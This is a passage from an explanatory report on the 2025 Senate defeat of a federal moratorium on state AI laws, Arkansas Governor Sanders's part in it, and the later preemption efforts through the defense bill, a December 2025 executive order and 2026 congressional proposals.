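The metaphor assumes that each experiment stays in its own state. *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025), published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, quotes Neil Chilson, a critic of state AI laws, as objecting, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." A developer is unlikely to build a separate model for California, so California's rules can affect users in Little Rock who never voted for them. Arkansas's laws mostly affect people within the state, by punishing someone there for possessing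 an abusive image or letting someone there sue over a fake advertisement.

This objection would have been a good reason to preempt laws on how companies build AI models and leave the rest to the states. The Senate version was badly suited to that purpose. *Senate's Rebranded AI Moratorium Is Fatally Flawed* (Cochrane and Fitzhenry, 2025), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, compares California's $1.9 billion BEAD award with the state's annual budget of about $327 billion. California could afford to refuse the money and keep regulating. A smaller, rural state like Arkansas would have found that much harder, so the Senate plan put the most pressure on the states whose laws least worried its supporters. Neither Sanders's op-ed nor the governors' letter mentioned broadband, although it was probably their best argument against Cruz's version.

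## The Senate vote and the later attempts to override state AI laws

The governors sent their letter on Friday, June 27, 2025, and the Senate voted early the following Tuesday. In between, Cruz rewrote the moratorium once more and came close to saving it.

### June 27 to July 1, 2025

The parliamentarian approved the clause that Friday, which helped Cruz because opponents now needed votes to remove it. She had cleared it the weekend before, then reopened her review during the week amid confusion over how much broadband money was at stake. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that if every Democrat voted to remove the clause, four Republicans would have to join them.

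Blackburn and Hawley already opposed the moratorium, so Cruz spent the weekend trying to win Blackburn over. On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn announced a compromise that cut the pause from ten years to five, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. It also exempted some kinds of state law, including laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and a person's name, voice and likeness. CIO Dive also names laws against unfair or deceptive practices. The likeness exemption was meant for Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects singers from AI copies of their voices.

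But the exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Bullock and Arnold, the lawyers who had questioned Cruz's funding condition, published a reading of the new text that same evening. They expected courts to apply the burden condition to every item on the list because it came at the end, after a comma. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, and AI companies bear nearly all of its burden. On that reading, the compromise would probably have failed to protect the law Blackburn most wanted to save. Companies could also have sued to stop a state from enforcing its law, so states would have faced litigation even where they had the better argument.

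Supporters of the moratorium read the text more generously. R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* describes the new items as examples of the general laws that Cruz's text already exempted. The drafters may have intended that, but a state relying on an exemption would still have had to show that its law did not burden AI too much, and nobody knew how much of a burden was allowed.

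The money was no clearer. According to Arnold and Bullock (2025), the text of June 30 still put states' existing BEAD awards at risk.

Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday, June 30. She told Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". She also said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. Sanders had made much the same point in her op-ed, complaining that Congress had failed to act. That night Blackburn and Cantwell introduced an amendment to remove the clause.

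The Senate voted to remove the moratorium from the budget bill after 4 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, during an all-night session. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that even Cruz voted for removal. Tillis, who opposed the whole budget bill, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium.

The 99 to 1 vote greatly exaggerates how many senators objected to overriding state AI laws. Cruz still favored overriding them, and said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement" the night before. Cruz had an interest in blaming one senator, but some of his opponents also thought the result had been close. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that only hours earlier the moratorium had looked as if it might survive.

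The Center for American Progress had opposed the moratorium, but its *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* also warned against reading too much into the vote. It blamed the defeat on poor drafting and on the effort to fit the clause into a budget bill. That is persuasive as an explanation of the margin. The contest was over a handful of Republican votes, and once Blackburn had withdrawn her support, Republicans who liked the moratorium had little to gain by going on record for a losing and unpopular clause.

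### How much Sanders mattered

The Arkansas Governor's Office began its headline about the vote with "Following Calls from Sanders" and cited her op-ed and letter. The statement also included "a special thank you" to Blackburn for getting the vote through. On X, Sanders called the result a "monumental win for Republican Governors".

Independent accounts give her a smaller part. Brown and O'Brien named her as the leader of a letter from most Republican governors. A longer Associated Press reconstruction, carried by Cheddar, credits a broad conservative campaign that included Republican governors, but does not name Sanders. It gives more space to Mike Davis, a conservative activist who went on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for technology companies. Davis said he also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral despite pressure from Lutnick,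 Cruz and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser. Davis was describing his own influence, so his account also calls for some skepticism.

Sanders joined the campaign late, in the last week of June. Attorneys general from 40 states and territories had written to Congress in May, and 260 state lawmakers had followed in early June. Adams described her as joining "a chorus of voices", which included Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had threatened to vote against the whole bill if the moratorium stayed in. The House had passed its version by a single vote and would have to vote again on the Senate's, so Greene's threat put more direct pressure on Congress than any letter.

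The letter does not explain Blackburn's decision either. She agreed to the compromise two days after the governors sent the letter, then backed out after a day of criticism of the burden condition, which did not exist when they wrote. The votes of Arkansas's senators, Boozman and Cotton, are not evidence either way about Sanders's influence, since every senator except Tillis voted the same way.

The best argument for Sanders's importance is that the 17 governors who signed the letter led states with 32 of the Senate's 53 Republicans, including Thune, the majority leader. Axios (2025) reported that Republican opposition came from members who valued their states' AI laws and worried about losing internet grants. A senator could more easily dismiss a complaint from a podcast host than one from the governor who would have to run the broadband program. Sanders was also hard to portray as an enemy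 of Trump.

Sanders probably made it easier for Republicans to oppose the moratorium, and she gave governors a collective voice they had lacked. But Blackburn's withdrawal was the turning point, and the clause would probably have failed that night even without Sanders. The Markup (2025) similarly attributed the defeat to a small Republican rebellion combined with united Democratic opposition.

### Whether the vote let Arkansas's laws take effect

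Her office also said that, thanks to the vote, Acts 927, 159 and 977 "can go into effect". Taken literally, this was wrong. The moratorium would have restricted only enforcement, so the acts were due to take effect on August 5 however the Senate voted.

The vote removed a risk to enforcement, though the risk varied by act. The June 29 text named child sexual abuse material and likeness among its exemptions, so Arkansas would have had a good argument that Acts 977 and 159 were exempt, but it would still have had to satisfy the burden condition. Act 159 would have had a better chance than Tennessee's ELVIS Act, at least as Bullock and Arnold describe the Tennessee law, because Act 159 also covers voices copied without AI.

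Act 927, on the ownership of AI output, fell under none of the moratorium's named exemptions, but it contains nothing for state officials to enforce. Private parties would rely on it in lawsuits against each other, and a court would have had to decide whether applying it there counted as enforcement by the state. The press release would have been more accurate if it had said "can be enforced without a possible federal challenge."

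### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 with the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defense policy bill. Congress passes one every year, which makes it attractive to anyone with a proposal that might fail alone. But the NDAA does not go through reconciliation, so supporters needed 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats.

This time Trump publicly led the campaign. On November 18 he called for "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", according to Axios' *Trump backs ban on state AI laws*. He said state rules threatened the investment driving the economy, and that a federal standard could still protect children. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, was working to put preemption in the defense bill.

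In June, Sanders could treat the moratorium as Congress's addition to Trump's bill. This time Trump himself backed preemption, but she still opposed it. "Drop the preemption plan now and protect our kids and communities," she wrote on social media (Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, called the attempt to pass preemption through the defense bill "an insult to voters", and Hawley also objected.

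The new plan had the same weakness Sanders had identified in the old one. Trump spoke of a federal standard, but the proposal for the defense bill would have overridden most state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws*.

Her office took a different tone less than two weeks after Nusca's report. Asked about the plan, it said Sanders "supports President Trump's leadership to unleash American AI dominance" and looked forward to working with his administration to win the race with China and "also protect Americans", according to *Congress Could Slip a Major AI Regulation Change Into the NDAA* (Adams, 2025), published on December 2.

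The December answer did not mention preemption or the states, and it neither repeated nor withdrew her demand that Congress drop the plan. The two statements do not contradict each other, because a governor can support Trump's wider AI policy while opposing preemption. Her office did not explain the change in emphasis.

Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the plan had lost momentum and lacked support. House leaders left it out of the final defense bill that month. Scalise said the bill was not the "best place" for it and that Republicans would look for another way.

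### Trump's executive order of December 11

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States with AI laws that the administration considered "onerous" would lose access to BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after states paid to build their networks. Trump also asked White House officials to draft a law that would set a national policy and override conflicting state laws.

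An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot cancel a state law. Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Arkansas could continue enforcing its AI laws unless a court or Congress stopped it. But a state can give up a law to avoid a lawsuit or keep a grant, so the order could work even if the administration never won a case.

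Bedayn (2025), in *Trump signs executive order to override AI regulations by states*, reported that the order did not seek to preempt child safety laws or rules on how state governments buy and use AI. This seemed to meet the concern that Sanders had stressed most. But the exemption appears in the order's instructions for the proposed federal law, not in the section creating the task force. The task force could therefore challenge a child safety law without breaching the exemption's wording, though such a law would be an odd target.

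The order posed little practical risk to Arkansas. Act 977 is a child safety law, and the center's recommendations on government AI concern the state's own purchases. Acts 159 and 927 fit neither category, but they are very different from the laws the administration was worried about. The order named only one law, Colorado's act on AI discrimination.

### Pressure on Republican states in 2026

The White House also tried to stop new laws before they passed, including in Republican-controlled states. A White House memo helped defeat an AI bill in Utah, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*. In Florida, the state Senate passed an AI Bill of Rights that DeSantis supported, but the Republican speaker of the state House refused to bring it to a vote and said he agreed with the White House about state AI laws. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump to complain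 about the pressure.

MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reported that opponents of an AI liability bill in Missouri warned it could cost the state $900 million in broadband funding. Bills on the most advanced AI models stalled or shrank in Nebraska, while bills to protect children, particularly from companion chatbots, kept moving. Because child safety laws were exempt, legislators were turning to the kind of law Arkansas already had.

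Arkansas had no regular legislative session in 2026, so Sanders had no major AI bill to defend against the White House or abandon.

The pressure only partly worked. In June, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order. But in Colorado, where the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both sued over the state's AI law, Polis signed a weaker replacement in May, before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

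### The 2026 proposals in Congress

On March 20, the White House published its recommendations for a national law. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, they covered seven areas, including child protection, intellectual property and the preemption of some state laws. The plan offered more than the bare moratorium of 2025, but EPIC called it "light on protection".

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in early June that would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states objected in a letter described in Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another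 state AI law preemption*. They argued that the draft would override state protections without replacing them, and that companies would use its broad wording to attack laws it was never meant to cover.

Most of Arkansas's laws would have been fairly safe under such a rule because they govern how people use AI. Act 927's provision on who owns a trained model comes closest to regulating development.

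A second offer, reported a few days later, was aimed more directly at the Republicans who had rebelled in 2025. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House was negotiating a package that would block state AI regulation for three years. In return, Congress would pass the Kids Online Safety Act, federal age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which would protect people against unauthorized digital copies of their voice and likeness. Blackburn was leading work on the text. A year earlier she had named the Kids Online Safety Act as one of her conditions for accepting preemption, so the offer partly met her terms.

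The deal would have addressed part of Sanders's objection because it covered two of her main concerns, children's safety online and the misuse of people's likenesses. Free speech groups opposed the deal. A federal age check could face the same kind of First Amendment challenge that defeated Arkansas's 2023 social media law.

Sanders appears to have said nothing in public about preemption in 2026, and she is not known to have signed any letter or joint statement on that year's proposals. It is unclear whether she still held the view she expressed in November 2025. DeSantis remained openly opposed. On June 11 he said that preemption without broader federal rules would be an "amnesty for Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *DeSantis lambastes White House over possibility of blocking state-level AI laws* (2026).

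On July 1, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that existing federal law already overrides parts of state laws like Colorado's original act. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law.

Congress had still not passed a preemption law by the end of November 2026. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was also from Obernolte and Trahan and was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. It would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could keep their general laws, their protections for minors and their rules for people and businesses that use AI. The bill should therefore not affect the three Arkansas acts that Sanders cited in 2025.

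On November 19, Trahan proposed going further in the states' favor with "floor preemption", in which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep any law that protected people more. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill's sponsors were already rewriting it along these lines. Courts or a federal agency would have the difficult job of deciding which of two different safety laws protects people more.
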